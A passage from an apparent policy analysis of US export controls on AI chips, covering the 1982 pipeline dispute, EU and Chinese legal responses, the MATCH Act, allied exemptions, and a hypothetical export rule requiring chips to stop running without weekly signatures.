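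Chip designers would still have reason to care about the difference. If BIS can issue a rule without notice or comment, it can also withdraw it quickly, as it showed with the AI Diffusion Rule. Firmware is easy to change, but a company that builds the feature into its circuits has to commit years before the chip goes on sale. It may hesitate to do so for a rule that depends on the courts' reluctance to intervene.

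A court might also review the order more strictly in a criminal case, though few large chip makers would risk prosecution to get that review. A company charged with wilfully shipping chips without the feature could argue in its defence that the rule was invalid. The judge would then probably have to decide what ECRA allows, not just whether BIS had made an extreme error.

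## The Soviet gas pipeline dispute of 1982

Foreign governments can resist an American export rule without going to a US court. Several did so in 1982, after the Reagan administration forbade European companies to supply the Soviet Union with pipeline equipment based on American technology. The administration withdrew the rule within five months. The rule is the closest the United States has come to telling its allies as a group how they may use American technology. European governments could raise many of the same objections to a rule requiring licence-enforcing features on AI chips.

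### The June 1982 rule

The pipeline was to carry natural gas from northern Siberia to Western Europe. It needed turbines to drive the compressors that push gas along the line. European manufacturers were building these turbines under licence from General Electric (here, a private contract to use its design), and General Electric supplied the rotors.

On 30 December 1981 the Reagan administration stopped American exports of gas pipeline equipment to the Soviet Union, which it held responsible for martial law in Poland. Perlow (1983), in *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*, describes two gaps in the ban. John Brown in Britain and Nuovo Pignone in Italy already had some of the American turbine rotors, and Alsthom-Atlantique in France had a licence to make more.

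On 22 June 1982 the Commerce Department amended the EAR to close these gaps. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) set out what the new rule covered:

- oil and gas equipment of US origin, which nobody in a third country could reexport to the Soviet Union without US permission;
- equipment from foreign subsidiaries of American companies, even if it contained no American parts or technology;
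- foreign products derived directly from US technical data, and the output of plants based on such data.

The last of these was a direct product rule with both a technology route and a plant route. *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (Voetelink, 2023) describes it as a revision of the predecessor of today's national security provision. The earlier version had applied only if the foreign importer had to give a written assurance before receiving the data. After June 1982, the rule applied if an American company received royalties for the technology, or if the foreign company had promised in a private contract to follow US export rules. If there were royalties, the rule applied regardless of when the technology had left the United States. Dresser (France), a subsidiary of a Dallas company, had licensed its compressor technology in 1976 and now needed US permission to deliver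 compressors it had already agreed to sell.

The 1982 rule restricted where equipment could go but not how it worked. The General Electric rotors already in Europe remained usable, and manufacturers could build them into turbines whether or not Washington approved. By contrast, the owner of an accelerator with offline licensing would need new permission after delivery to keep using it.

### Orders to ship

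The rule came during a severe recession, and the contracts were large. West German company AEG-Kanis's order for 47 turbines was worth 650 million marks and supported more than 1,000 jobs. Nuovo Pignone's contract was worth $700 million.

Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which lets a minister forbid companies in Britain to obey foreign measures that damage British trade. At the end of June the government made an order naming the US reexport controls. In early August it directed four companies, including John Brown, not to comply with them. A company that disobeyed the British direction could be fined.

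France went further and requisitioned Dresser (France)'s services on 23 August, ordering the company to finish and deliver its compressors. On 26 August, under police supervision, three of the 21 compressors left for Riga on a Soviet ship. Appleton (1984) reports in *Dresser Industries* that the company's employees risked civil and criminal penalties in France if they refused. The US government replied that Dresser (France) had encouraged the order, and that an American executive with power over the subsidiary had chosen to disregard the US controls.

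The Commerce Department asked for an order against Dresser (France) two hours after the ship sailed, and obtained it the same day. By early October it had temporarily denied export privileges to six European companies:

| Company | Date of order | Shipment |
|---|---|---|
| Dresser (France) | 26 August | Three compressors |
| Creusot-Loire, France | 26 August | The same compressors |
| Nuovo Pignone, Italy | 4 September | Two turbines with General Electric rotors |
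| John Brown, Britain | 9 September | Six turbines with General Electric rotors |
| AEG-Kanis, West Germany | 5 October | Two turbines with rotors made under licence |
| Mannesmann, West Germany | 5 October | The same two turbines |

The first orders cut the companies off from all US goods and technology. In September the administration narrowed the penalties to oil and gas equipment, partly because officials feared that a complete ban would ruin John Brown and embarrass the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige estimated that the orders would cost each of the first four companies between $75 million and $600 million in lost sales over three years, and would cost American companies about $600 million.

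These companies accepted serious penalties because their own governments wanted the equipment delivered. When BIS restricted sales to Huawei in 2020, no allied government ordered its companies to keep shipping. TSMC and others complied well with the Huawei rule, but this is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if their own governments told them to disobey.

### The settlement

Neither the US courts nor Congress ended the dispute. A federal court twice refused Dresser emergency relief without deciding whether the US had jurisdiction. A bill to overturn the controls failed in September, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

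On 13 November President Reagan lifted the controls and announced a "substantial agreement" with the Europeans, under which they would restrict credit to the Soviet Union and buy no more Soviet gas while they studied other sources of energy. Three hours later, France said it was not a party to the agreement. It considered the sanctions illegal and did not want to appear to have made concessions in return for their removal.

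The controls might have failed even with European help. The European Communities argued that the Soviet pipeline system had enough spare capacity for the first deliveries, and the Soviet Union was reportedly developing its own rotors in Leningrad. Perlow recalls an earlier embargo, under the Kennedy administration, in which the United States got West Germany to cancel sales of wide pipe. The Soviet ambassador later thanked the American official George Ball because the embargo had forced the Soviet Union to build its own pipe factories.

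### The Sensor ruling

While the governments negotiated, a court in The Hague examined the rule under international law. According to a case summary by the legal study service Quimbee, Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had agreed to sell 2,400 strings of geophones to a French buyer. Geophones detect vibrations in the ground and help companies search for oil and gas. These were going to the Soviet Union, so Sensor refused to deliver them, citing the US embargo.

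The judge ruled on 17 September 1982 in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*. Dutch law governed the contract, but a Dutch court could take account of another country's mandatory rules if the contract had a close enough connection with that country. The judge therefore asked whether international law allowed the United States to regulate this sale, and considered three grounds:

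1. Nationality did not justify the rule. Sensor was a Dutch company because its founders had formed it under Dutch law, and a 1956 treaty between the Netherlands and the United States said the same. The answer might have been different if Americans had set up Sensor to evade the embargo, but nobody had shown that.
2. The protective principle lets a state regulate acts abroad that endanger its security, its creditworthiness or similar interests. The judge held that the foreign policy aims of the embargo were not interests of this kind.
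3. The effects doctrine did not help either, because a Dutch company's export of non-American goods to the Soviet Union had no direct and unlawful effect inside the United States.

After rejecting all three, the judge ordered Sensor to deliver. The ruling is clear, but its authority is limited because it came from one judge in urgent proceedings and concerned the part of the rule on subsidiaries rather than the part on products of US technology. It also depended on the weakness of the American reason for the embargo, and a government writing a chip rule would try to give a stronger one.

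### Applying the law to a chip sold in Germany

International law lets a state make rules for people and events abroad if it has a genuine connection with them. Suppose the United States required every chip in class 3A090 to stop working when its digital licence expired, and a German carmaker bought some of these chips from Taiwan.

Territory is the least controversial connection, since a state may regulate what happens within its borders. It does not cover TSMC making the chips in Taiwan or the carmaker using them in Germany, but it does cover Nvidia's work in California. If Nvidia signs firmware there, the US government may require it to sign only firmware that contains the licence check, even though the carmaker would notice the result in Germany.

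A state may also regulate its nationals wherever they are, which again covers Nvidia but not TSMC or the carmaker. A mandate on American-designed chips therefore has a respectable basis in international law, regardless of the machines used to make them. When TSMC makes a European design, the machines and software may be the only American connection.

In 1982 the European Communities rejected American origin as a basis for US jurisdiction over goods and technology abroad, writing that "Goods and technology do not have any nationality". They cited rulings by courts in Hong Kong and Antwerp that US jurisdiction does not follow American goods once they are unloaded in another country. Voetelink agrees that an object cannot have a nationality that would justify the direct product rules.

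The Reagan administration's narrower argument was that licensed technology remained American property, and subject to American rules, for as long as the contract lasted, because a licensing contract does not transfer ownership. Appleton found little legal authority for this or for Dresser's reply. The argument may work better for firmware, which a chip maker can license to its customers, than for the chip itself, which the carmaker buys outright. It would not apply to a chip with European firmware.

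BIS might ask the carmaker to sign a certificate promising to leave the feature switched on. The 1982 rule also relied partly on private promises to obey US export law, and the European Communities argued that a company cannot give another state jurisdiction by contract and cannot stop its own government from objecting.

Under the effects doctrine, a state may regulate foreign conduct that has a direct, substantial and foreseeable effect inside its territory. An unrestricted chip in a German car factory has no such effect in the United States. Someone might steal it, smuggle it to China and use it to develop a weapon, but that chain has too many steps. Teter rejects the effects doctrine as a basis for the Entity List versions of the direct product rule because their causal chains are similarly remote.

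### Whether security is a good enough reason

Of these grounds, only the protective principle could plausibly cover the German carmaker. Its usual examples are espionage and counterfeiting a state's currency.

The administration could not easily rely on this principle in 1982 because it had issued the pipeline rule under the foreign policy section of the export control statute, not the national security section. The European Communities stressed that choice. Voetelink suggests that the United States learned from it, since BIS has cited national security as at least part of the reason for each recent expansion of the direct product rule.

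A government can easily cite security, but it is harder to settle how closely other states may examine the claim. Teter thinks international law would probably tolerate controls on particular dangerous products, provided the government acts in good faith. This test comes from a 2019 World Trade Organization (WTO) decision on Russian restrictions on goods from Ukraine. The panel let states decide what their essential security interests are, but said they could not avoid their obligations by relabelling trade interests as security interests.

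A mandate limited to powerful chips would do fairly well on this test, but less well if the US government also used it to raise money or win trade concessions.

Resar's *Self-Protection in World Society* is much more critical, describing the protective principle as a narrow exception for grave crimes that governments have stretched to cover more and more conduct, with "essentially unbounded" results. If any powerful technology can threaten security, the principle could justify worldwide rules on laboratory equipment, batteries or software as easily as on chips.

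Voetelink takes a position between these two, arguing that the direct product rules are lawful in principle but that the United States should explain why it needs to regulate beyond its borders, because it is "a big step" from espionage to the development of AI. Voetelink was writing about rules aimed at China, and the step is bigger for a German carmaker, whose government is a US ally.

The protective principle applies to conduct directed against a state's security, but the carmaker is only designing cars. The United States would have to argue that selling any unrestricted accelerator endangers its security because nobody can control where the chip goes next. That argument is reasonable for countries with a record of smuggling, but weak for Germany as long as BIS lets ordinary buyers there get the chips without an export licence.

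### The lack of a court

Even if a mandate broke international law, Germany would have trouble finding a court that could stop it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) hears disputes between states only if both have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in 1985, during a case brought by Nicaragua. Teter concludes that the ICJ could hear a challenge to the Entity List rules only if the United States agreed, which is very unlikely.

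Friendship treaties may offer another route. Iran used a 1955 treaty to sue the United States over sanctions, because both countries had agreed in it to let the ICJ settle disputes. Harper, in the *Virginia Journal of International Law*, examines whether other countries could copy this strategy. The United States also has a friendship treaty with Germany, but Germany would have to show that the chip rule broke a specific promise in the treaty and that the treaty's dispute clause gave the court jurisdiction.

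Iran's experience is not very encouraging. It filed one of its cases in 2016 and got a judgment in 2023, after the United States had ended the treaty. The court found that the United States had broken parts of the treaty but refused to consider Iran's largest claim, which concerned its central bank.

The United States has already accepted the WTO's jurisdiction but can prevent a decision from taking effect. The WTO's main agreement on trade in goods restricts export bans and similar measures, with an exception for essential security interests. If a panel found that a chip mandate did not qualify for the exception, the United States could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body. The United States has blocked appointments to that body for years, leaving it with no members, so the appeal would go undecided while those seats stay empty. After a panel rejected its security defence of steel and aluminium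 tariffs in December 2022, the United States appealed and kept the tariffs in place.

US courts would not provide a remedy either. The US government has sovereign immunity, so a foreign state cannot sue it without its consent, and Congress has barred private parties from using WTO agreements to challenge federal agencies. A European government that objected to a mandate would therefore have to bargain, as in 1982, or use its own laws.

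### The EU blocking statute

The European Union adopted its blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, in 1996 in response to US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids people and companies in the EU from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex, whether by acting or by deliberately failing to act. EU courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws. Companies can sue to recover losses caused by those laws, and can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously harm them or the EU.

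The Commission expanded the annex in 2018, when the United States restored sanctions on Iran. Tehran Bureau's *Dutch court finds "force majeure" argument inadmissible* describes a dispute that resembles the Sensor case. A Dutch company had agreed to inspect pipelines in Iran but stopped when the sanctions returned. In April 2020 a Rotterdam court held that the risk of US sanctions did not by itself excuse the company from its contract.

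The EU's highest court was more cautious in 2021, when it ruled on a case about Telekom Deutschland ending its contracts with an Iranian bank. The court held that the blocking statute applies even without an order from a US authority, but it told national judges to consider whether keeping a contract in force would cost the company too much. That cost could be very high for a company that depended on American chips or customers.

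Neither the original annex nor the 2018 update included the EAR. The Commission could add a chip mandate unless the European Parliament or the member states objected. The German carmaker could then not lawfully promise BIS to keep the licence check switched on. This would protect it from a duty it disliked but might also leave it without chips, because Nvidia could refuse to sell to anyone who did not sign.

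The statute would be harder to use against a feature already in the chip. The carmaker makes no promise and only buys the product on offer, so it is doubtful that the purchase would count as "complying" with US law. The statute also does not cover TSMC when it acts from Taiwan. France could requisition compressors in 1982 because the factory was in France, but Germany cannot requisition accelerators from a factory in Taiwan, and the plant TSMC is building in Dresden is for older processes.

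The right to recover losses might be more useful. If a US order disabled the carmaker's chips and halted its production line, the carmaker could try to sue Nvidia and collect from its assets in the EU. A court would have to decide whether Nvidia or the US government had caused the loss. Even an uncertain threat of a lawsuit could make a chip maker less willing to accept a mandate that included an off switch.

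### The anti-coercion instrument

The EU's newer law, the anti-coercion instrument (Regulation 2023/2675), took effect in December 2023. It lets the EU retaliate when another country restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy, but it does not tell companies what to do.

The Commission first examines the measure, normally for up to four months. The member states then decide by qualified majority whether the measure is coercion, so no single government can veto the decision. If talks fail, the Commission can restrict imports, exports, services, investment, public contracts or the protection of intellectual property. It could, for example, respond to pressure over chips by limiting an American cloud company's access to European government contracts.

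A feature mandate that applied only to products would probably not count as coercion, because the United States would be trying to control chips rather than change European policy. A rule can be unlawful under international law without being coercive in this sense. Washington would probably be engaging in coercion if it threatened to cut off chips unless the EU adopted the same mandate or weakened its own technology laws.

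BIS's November 2026 warning to countries that "tolerate evasion" comes closer to the definition than a mandate would, because it presses governments to change how they enforce the rules. If BIS acted on that warning against an EU member, the Commission would have a plausible case, but it would still need most member states to support retaliation against the country that controls their supply of advanced chips. Some of them would probably prefer to ask for an exemption.

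## Dutch and Japanese exemptions and China's counter-rule

Since 2022 the United States has mostly avoided another dispute like the one over the pipeline by exempting its allies from direct product rules. When BIS wrote its provisions on Russia, it exempted countries that adopted similar controls. It did much the same in December 2024, when it extended the rule to chipmaking machines. A bill before Congress would put a deadline on that arrangement, and China has responded with its own direct product rule.

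### The chip inside the machine

AI chip factories depend on equipment from a few countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon, and Japan's Tokyo Electron makes equipment for several other steps. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) points out that the United States therefore cannot keep such equipment from Chinese chipmakers by controlling American exports alone.

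BIS tried to close this gap with two new provisions. One covers certain advanced machines going to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The other covers a wider range of machines if a Chinese company marked with footnote 5 on the Entity List takes part in the sale. Under both, a chip inside the machine can be enough to bring it under US jurisdiction. Suppose a South Korean company builds an etching machine:

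1. A plant in Taiwan uses US equipment to make a cheap controller chip.
2. The Korean company installs the chip in its machine.
3. The machine now contains a product of US equipment, so it is subject to the EAR if it is going to China.
4. BIS can require a licence for the sale, even if every other part is Korean.

Nearly every chip plant has some US equipment, so Allen and Goldston conclude that the rule treats "effectively all chips on earth" as American. A toolmaker could therefore remove every American part from its machine and still fall under the rule.

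### Who was exempt, and why

BIS exempted exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and Britain, from the licence requirement but did not give up its claim to jurisdiction over them. The exemption depends on where a machine ships from. ASML could send a covered machine from the Netherlands to China without a US licence under these provisions, though it might need a Dutch one. A Dutch or Japanese company that built the same kind of machine in Singapore or Malaysia would need a US licence to ship it from there to China, because neither country is on the list.

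South Korea, Taiwan and Israel are not on it either. The Netherlands and Japan had already restricted their own toolmakers in 2023, under a reported deal with Washington, and South Korea had adopted nothing equivalent. Allen and Goldston report that South Korea could gain an exemption later if it did. South Korea had a lot at stake, since the December rule also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor, which comes mostly from two Korean companies. The lack of equivalent controls probably also explains the absence of Taiwan, which has its own toolmakers and does not formally belong to the international groups that coordinate export controls. Equivalent controls can't have been a strict test, because the list includes countries like Iceland, but Iceland makes no chipmaking tools, so BIS gave up no control over toolmaking by exempting it.

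The Dutch had already been through this exchange with some of ASML's older lithography machines. In October 2023 BIS claimed jurisdiction over the machines, however little US content they had, unless the exporting country controlled them too. The Netherlands added them to its own control list in September 2024, and ASML then applied for licences in The Hague instead of Washington.

The United States accepted weaker controls from Japan and the Netherlands in return for their willing enforcement. Japan did not adopt the American presumption against granting licences. Unlike the United States, neither country barred its citizens from helping Chinese chipmakers or created an equivalent of the Entity List for those companies. Both governments announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan did not enforce its controls until July and the Netherlands until September. China's imports of chipmaking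 equipment in June and July rose from $2.9 billion in 2022 to $5 billion in 2023, according to a *Financial Times* analysis that Allen and Goldston cite, and most came from those two countries.

### The MATCH Act

Some members of Congress think the allies have had long enough, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would give them a deadline. The US government would list the equipment that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make in quantity at a comparable standard, and the Chinese plants that make advanced chips. It would then ask each supplier country to control exports of that equipment and exports to those plants. If a country missed the deadline, Commerce would have to extend US controls to that country's exports.

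ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the threat rests on the direct product rule, because the machines all rely on some American technology. Under the bill, Commerce could also end the allies' exemptions or restrict what foreign toolmakers may do with essential American components.

Restricting components has the firmest basis in international law. ASML gets its deep ultraviolet light sources from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego, so the US government can control their export. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a committee draft from April, gives such light sources as an example of equipment that might need controls.

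The deadline and the strictness of the controls have changed several times. The June text in the table is an amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives for the annual defence bill. The December column is based on Faisal's description of the version that congressional leaders had agreed to include.

| | As introduced, April 2026 | Committee draft, April 2026 | June 2026 amendment | Reported version, December 2026 |
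|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days | Not reported |
| Sales to listed Chinese plants | Refuse | Presume refusal | Presume refusal | Restricted |
| Servicing machines there | Refuse | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |

If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, a 150-day deadline would fall on 30 May 2027. The Netherlands took about six months just to put its 2023 controls into effect after announcing them.

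The bill's servicing rules are its closest equivalent to a licence-enforcing feature. A lithography machine needs regular repairs and calibration, and the bill also counts "updating software or firmware" as servicing. A Chinese plant that already owned a machine would therefore need continuing permission to keep it in good order. This control requires no off switch, but it takes effect slowly, and a well-equipped owner may learn to do the repairs itself. BIS could try something similar with AI chips by controlling firmware updates, although an AI chip can run for years without an update.

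The bill would also strengthen BIS's argument that Congress accepts the direct product method. It would apply to any item that "is or can be made subject to" the EAR, including a foreign product that contains chips presumably made with US technology. This would write the December 2024 method into statute and apply it to allies. The bill is better evidence than the 2024 statute on Iran, but it concerns chipmaking equipment and would expire after five years.

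Congressional leaders had agreed to add the bill to the defence bill, but on 8 December 2026 *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered it too broad and thought it might have to wait until the next year. The Russian news agency summary of the text posted on 8 December lists no provision on chipmaking equipment. As of 9 December, it was therefore doubtful that the final text would include the bill.

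### Objections from Europe

*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government told Politico the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, promised to do "everything in their power" to have it dropped, and Sjoerdsma planned talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December. China accounted for about a fifth of ASML's revenue. An earlier IO+ article, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk.

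Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Several ministers raised the matter with the US trade representative, who joined by video. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed" and that Europe's own controls had "no leakage". The German company Zeiss, which supplies ASML's optics, warned of supply chain disruption.

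European governments had mostly asked for better treatment under the AI Diffusion Rule. In 2026 the Dutch government went further and said that Washington should not decide what Dutch companies export. The two governments had tolerated a US claim of jurisdiction over Dutch machines as long as the exemption made it harmless. The strong reaction to a bill that would end the exemption is fairly good evidence that Dutch cooperation depended on it.

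Japan's position is harder to judge. The bill could affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, but neither IO+ nor Xinhua describes a Japanese campaign like the Dutch one. Japan's government may still oppose the bill but prefer to object in private.

US toolmakers have a commercial reason to want it. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official, told the Senate in 2023 that Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell China goods and services that their American competitors could not. A summary from Senator Kim, one of the sponsors, lists a level playing field among the bill's aims. The committee draft bars Commerce from extending the deadline in a way that would harm US companies' technological lead over allied ones. These commercial aims are politically understandable, but they make the controls harder to defend abroad as purely a security measure.

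### Whether allies could require a chip feature

An exemption works for chipmaking equipment because allied governments can impose their own controls where the machines are made. BIS could similarly exempt chip exports from any country that itself required the licence-enforcing feature. Allied governments would need the legal power to impose that requirement.

Allen and Goldston found that most allies can control more items by adding them to a list. The EU's export control regulation lets member states do this for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Netherlands used that power for chipmaking equipment in 2023. Japan relied on a 1949 foreign trade act. But no ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and their controls on uses and services are mostly limited to weapons of mass destruction and military applications.

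A government could probably use a list to require a licence for any accelerator without the feature, much as BIS could with a new ECCN, but only for goods leaving its territory. If a German carmaker buys chips from Taiwan, Germany has no export to control. Taiwan's government is best placed to impose the requirement, because production of nearly all the chips starts there and its authority over its own factories is undisputed. Among the allies, Taiwan already comes closest to controlling exports of advanced semiconductors to China as a whole.

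European governments could instead regulate what companies sell in Europe. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already sets security standards for many digital products, whoever makes them. It does not require anything like a chip that stops working without permission, so the EU's institutions would have to agree on new legislation.

A list control is also easy to avoid if production can move. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis cited by Allen and Goldston, Japanese companies moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal because Japan had no direct product rule. Advanced chip plants are far harder to move than chemical plants, but final assembly and packaging are less tied to Taiwan.

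Agreement among many countries would be slower still. The main international body for dual-use controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, needs consensus from its members, including Russia, and can take up to three years to add an item. Neither Taiwan nor China is a member.

### China's rare-earth rule

On 9 October 2025 China announced new controls on rare earths that also used the direct product method. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into powerful magnets for motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

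Notice 61 from China's commerce ministry set two tests for when goods made outside China would need a Chinese licence, and both were due to take effect on 1 December 2025. Under the content test, certain listed goods such as magnets would need a licence if controlled rare earths from China made up at least 0.1% of their value. Under the technology test, rare-earth materials and magnets would need a licence if they were made with Chinese technology for mining, refining or magnet production.

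Under the content test, a German company selling $1,000 worth of magnets would have needed a Chinese licence if they contained $1 of the controlled material, or 0.1% of their value. The usual American limit is 25%, although BIS has cut it to zero for some items, including certain chipmaking machines.

China planned to refuse licences for foreign military users. It would also generally refuse them for companies on its control lists and for subsidiaries those companies owned by half or more. It would review licences case by case for uses in making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the equipment to produce either. A toolmaker in an allied country could therefore have needed permission from Beijing for the magnets in its machine and from Washington to sell it.

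The rule was partly foreseeable, since Allen and Goldston had noted seven months earlier that China's recent laws copied several American powers, including the power to control goods abroad. China would face the same practical problem as BIS, because Chinese inspectors can't search a German magnet factory. As with BIS, its real sanction is to stop supply, in this case of the material.

### Two suspensions with the same end date

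BIS had published its affiliates rule on 30 September 2025, nine days before China's announcement. The rule extended US restrictions from companies on the Entity List and certain other lists to any company in which they held at least 50%. If a listed parent was subject to a special direct product provision, so was its subsidiary. A Malaysian company 60% owned by Huawei, for example, would have come under the Huawei provision without BIS having to find it and list it by name. China's 50% test for subsidiaries closely resembled the US one.

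President Trump and President Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and each side then suspended its new measures for about a year without having to accept that the other's rule was lawful. China's suspension covered six notices, including Notice 61 and the restrictions on rare-earth technology in Notice 62, according to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026).

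On 9 November 2026 BIS extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, and China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls to the same date. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that the two sides were still negotiating a broader trade deal.

Despite the truce, exporters still need Chinese licences for seven other rare earths that China restricted in April 2025, including dysprosium and terbium, which strengthen magnets. BIS also issued its data-centre rule a week after the truce's extension. China nevertheless extended a separate suspension on 24 November. That suspension lifts restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), though a ban on exports for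 US military use remains.

In the truce, the US set aside an extension of the direct product rule because China had threatened supplies, not because a court or an ally had objected. A chip mandate would give China a new reason to make such threats. Even if the mandate survived every legal challenge, a president might suspend it to secure supplies of magnets, which gives chip designers another reason to hesitate before building the feature into the hardware.

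### The H20 and the alleged back door

China has also objected directly to the idea of chips with built-in controls. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door security risks in the H20, about two weeks after the US government had agreed to let the company resume sales of the chip.

The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature, but it published no technical evidence of a back door. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The Chip Security Act had been introduced less than three months earlier and had not passed either chamber, so the proposed mandate alone had given China a public reason to distrust the chips.

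News outlets reported in August that Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20, particularly for government work. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips.

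Fear of back doors probably explains only part of China's restrictions on foreign chips. China had wanted its own chip industry long before anyone proposed tracking chips, and a dispute over the H20 does not explain a ban on all foreign chips in state-funded data centres. The timing is also consistent with a bargaining tactic, because Beijing was negotiating with Washington over trade throughout these months. Still, the American proposals made the restrictions easier to justify, and a mandatory off switch would make the accusation of back doors true.

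### Are companies removing US inputs?

Critics of the direct product rule often predict that it will drive foreign companies away from American technology. They may mean that Chinese buyers are leaving, that buyers elsewhere will leave, or that toolmakers will redesign their products. The evidence is much better for China than for the rest of the world.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before a new US licence requirement stopped shipments, but only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, when some US licences were available again. Its finance chief said that large orders had not come in, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. Faisal reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200 chips and had told investors not to expect revenue from China, although less advanced chips had brought in $2.4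 billion there in the latest quarter.

These figures measure lost sales, but they don't show how many customers would have left by choice, because Chinese buyers were under pressure from their own government. Some were paying smugglers for Nvidia chips or renting them abroad, which suggests that many still preferred American hardware when they could get it. The H20 had no licence-enforcing feature, so the episode shows how China reacted to the possibility of one.

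However, China still provided about a fifth of ASML's revenue in 2026, after several years of tightening controls. Chinese chipmakers have good reason to replace foreign machines and are trying to, but evidently they still need them.

**Buyers outside China** have shown little sign of leaving. Humain and G42 accepted the conditions on their chips, and some companies expect the Chip Security Act to increase their sales. Nvidia's decision to require monitoring software at foreign neoclouds will be a better test because it applies to ordinary commercial customers in many countries, but it is too recent to have affected sales figures.

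For toolmakers, the argument is still mostly a prediction, as it was when CNAS made it in 2024. ASML's $9 billion is an estimate of the sales it might lose under the MATCH Act, and it doesn't measure how many American parts ASML has replaced.

The December 2024 provisions also give toolmakers little reason to replace only a few American parts, because escaping US control would require an entire supply chain without American technology, down to the cheapest controller chip. That is too expensive for ASML or Tokyo Electron while most of their customers are outside China. China is willing to pay for one, and each new threat to its foreign suppliers gives it another reason to do so. If it succeeds, it could also sell the machines to other countries that want to make chips without American conditions.

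## Periodic signatures written as an export rule

No government has turned Buterin's proposal for weekly signatures into an export rule. Drafting one shows which chips it would cover and where it would need new law. The rule below is hypothetical, and BIS has proposed nothing like it.

### Five clauses

The example rule forbids anyone to export, reexport or transfer a 3A090 chip abroad unless the chip stops running without regular signatures from three bodies. It is written as a licence requirement with an exception, because an exception can require the buyer to make promises. Its main legal authority is section 4813 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title. BIS's *General Prohibitions*, the ten bans in part 736 of the EAR, would make it enforceable.

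| Clause in plain words | Existing legal hook |
|---|---|
| 1. Nobody may export, reexport or transfer a 3A090 chip to or within any foreign country without a licence. | The power to require licences; General Prohibition One for chips leaving the United States, and Three for foreign-made chips under 734.9 |
| 2. Clause 1 does not apply to a chip that stops running 14 days after its last valid set of signatures. | The power to create exceptions that further ECRA's objectives |
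| 3. BIS names three signing bodies. Every chip accepts the same weekly signatures, whoever owns it. | No specific power; BIS would rely on "any other action as is necessary" |
| 4. Each buyer promises to leave the check on and to get the same promise from the next buyer. | The power to put conditions on foreign persons; General Prohibition Nine, against breaking the terms of an exception |
| 5. Nobody may trade in, service or use a chip knowing that someone has unlawfully disabled its check. | General Prohibition Ten |

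Sales that already need a licence, such as those to China and Malaysia, would still need one, and BIS would grant it only if the chips had the feature.

The ban on altered chips works only because of the buyer's promise. Without that promise, a German carmaker could disable the check without breaking an export rule, and General Prohibition Ten would not stop people from later buying or servicing the chips.

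The exception would also have to require a secure clock that keeps time when the power is off and that the owner can't reset. Every chip accepts the same signatures, so an owner can save them up. Suppose a chip sits in a warehouse for 50 weeks while its owner collects each week's signatures. Without a secure clock, the chip could then use them one after another and keep running for nearly a year into a pause.

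BIS would have to decide how much tampering the chip must withstand. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate "guarantee processor" that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and can enforce rules on the chip. Early versions might have to be less secure. A firmware check would be available sooner but would be easier to defeat.

### Which chips the rule would cover

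| Chips | Would the rule apply? | Would they probably have the feature? |
|---|---|---|
| New chips sold to a German company | Yes | Yes |
| Chips sent from Taiwan to the United States and used there | No | Only if the maker chose to fit it |
| Chips already installed abroad | Not while the user and use stay the same | No |
| Chips whose owner changes | Yes abroad, no in the United States | Only those made with it |
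| Chinese-made chips | Yes, if the plant depends on listed US equipment | No |

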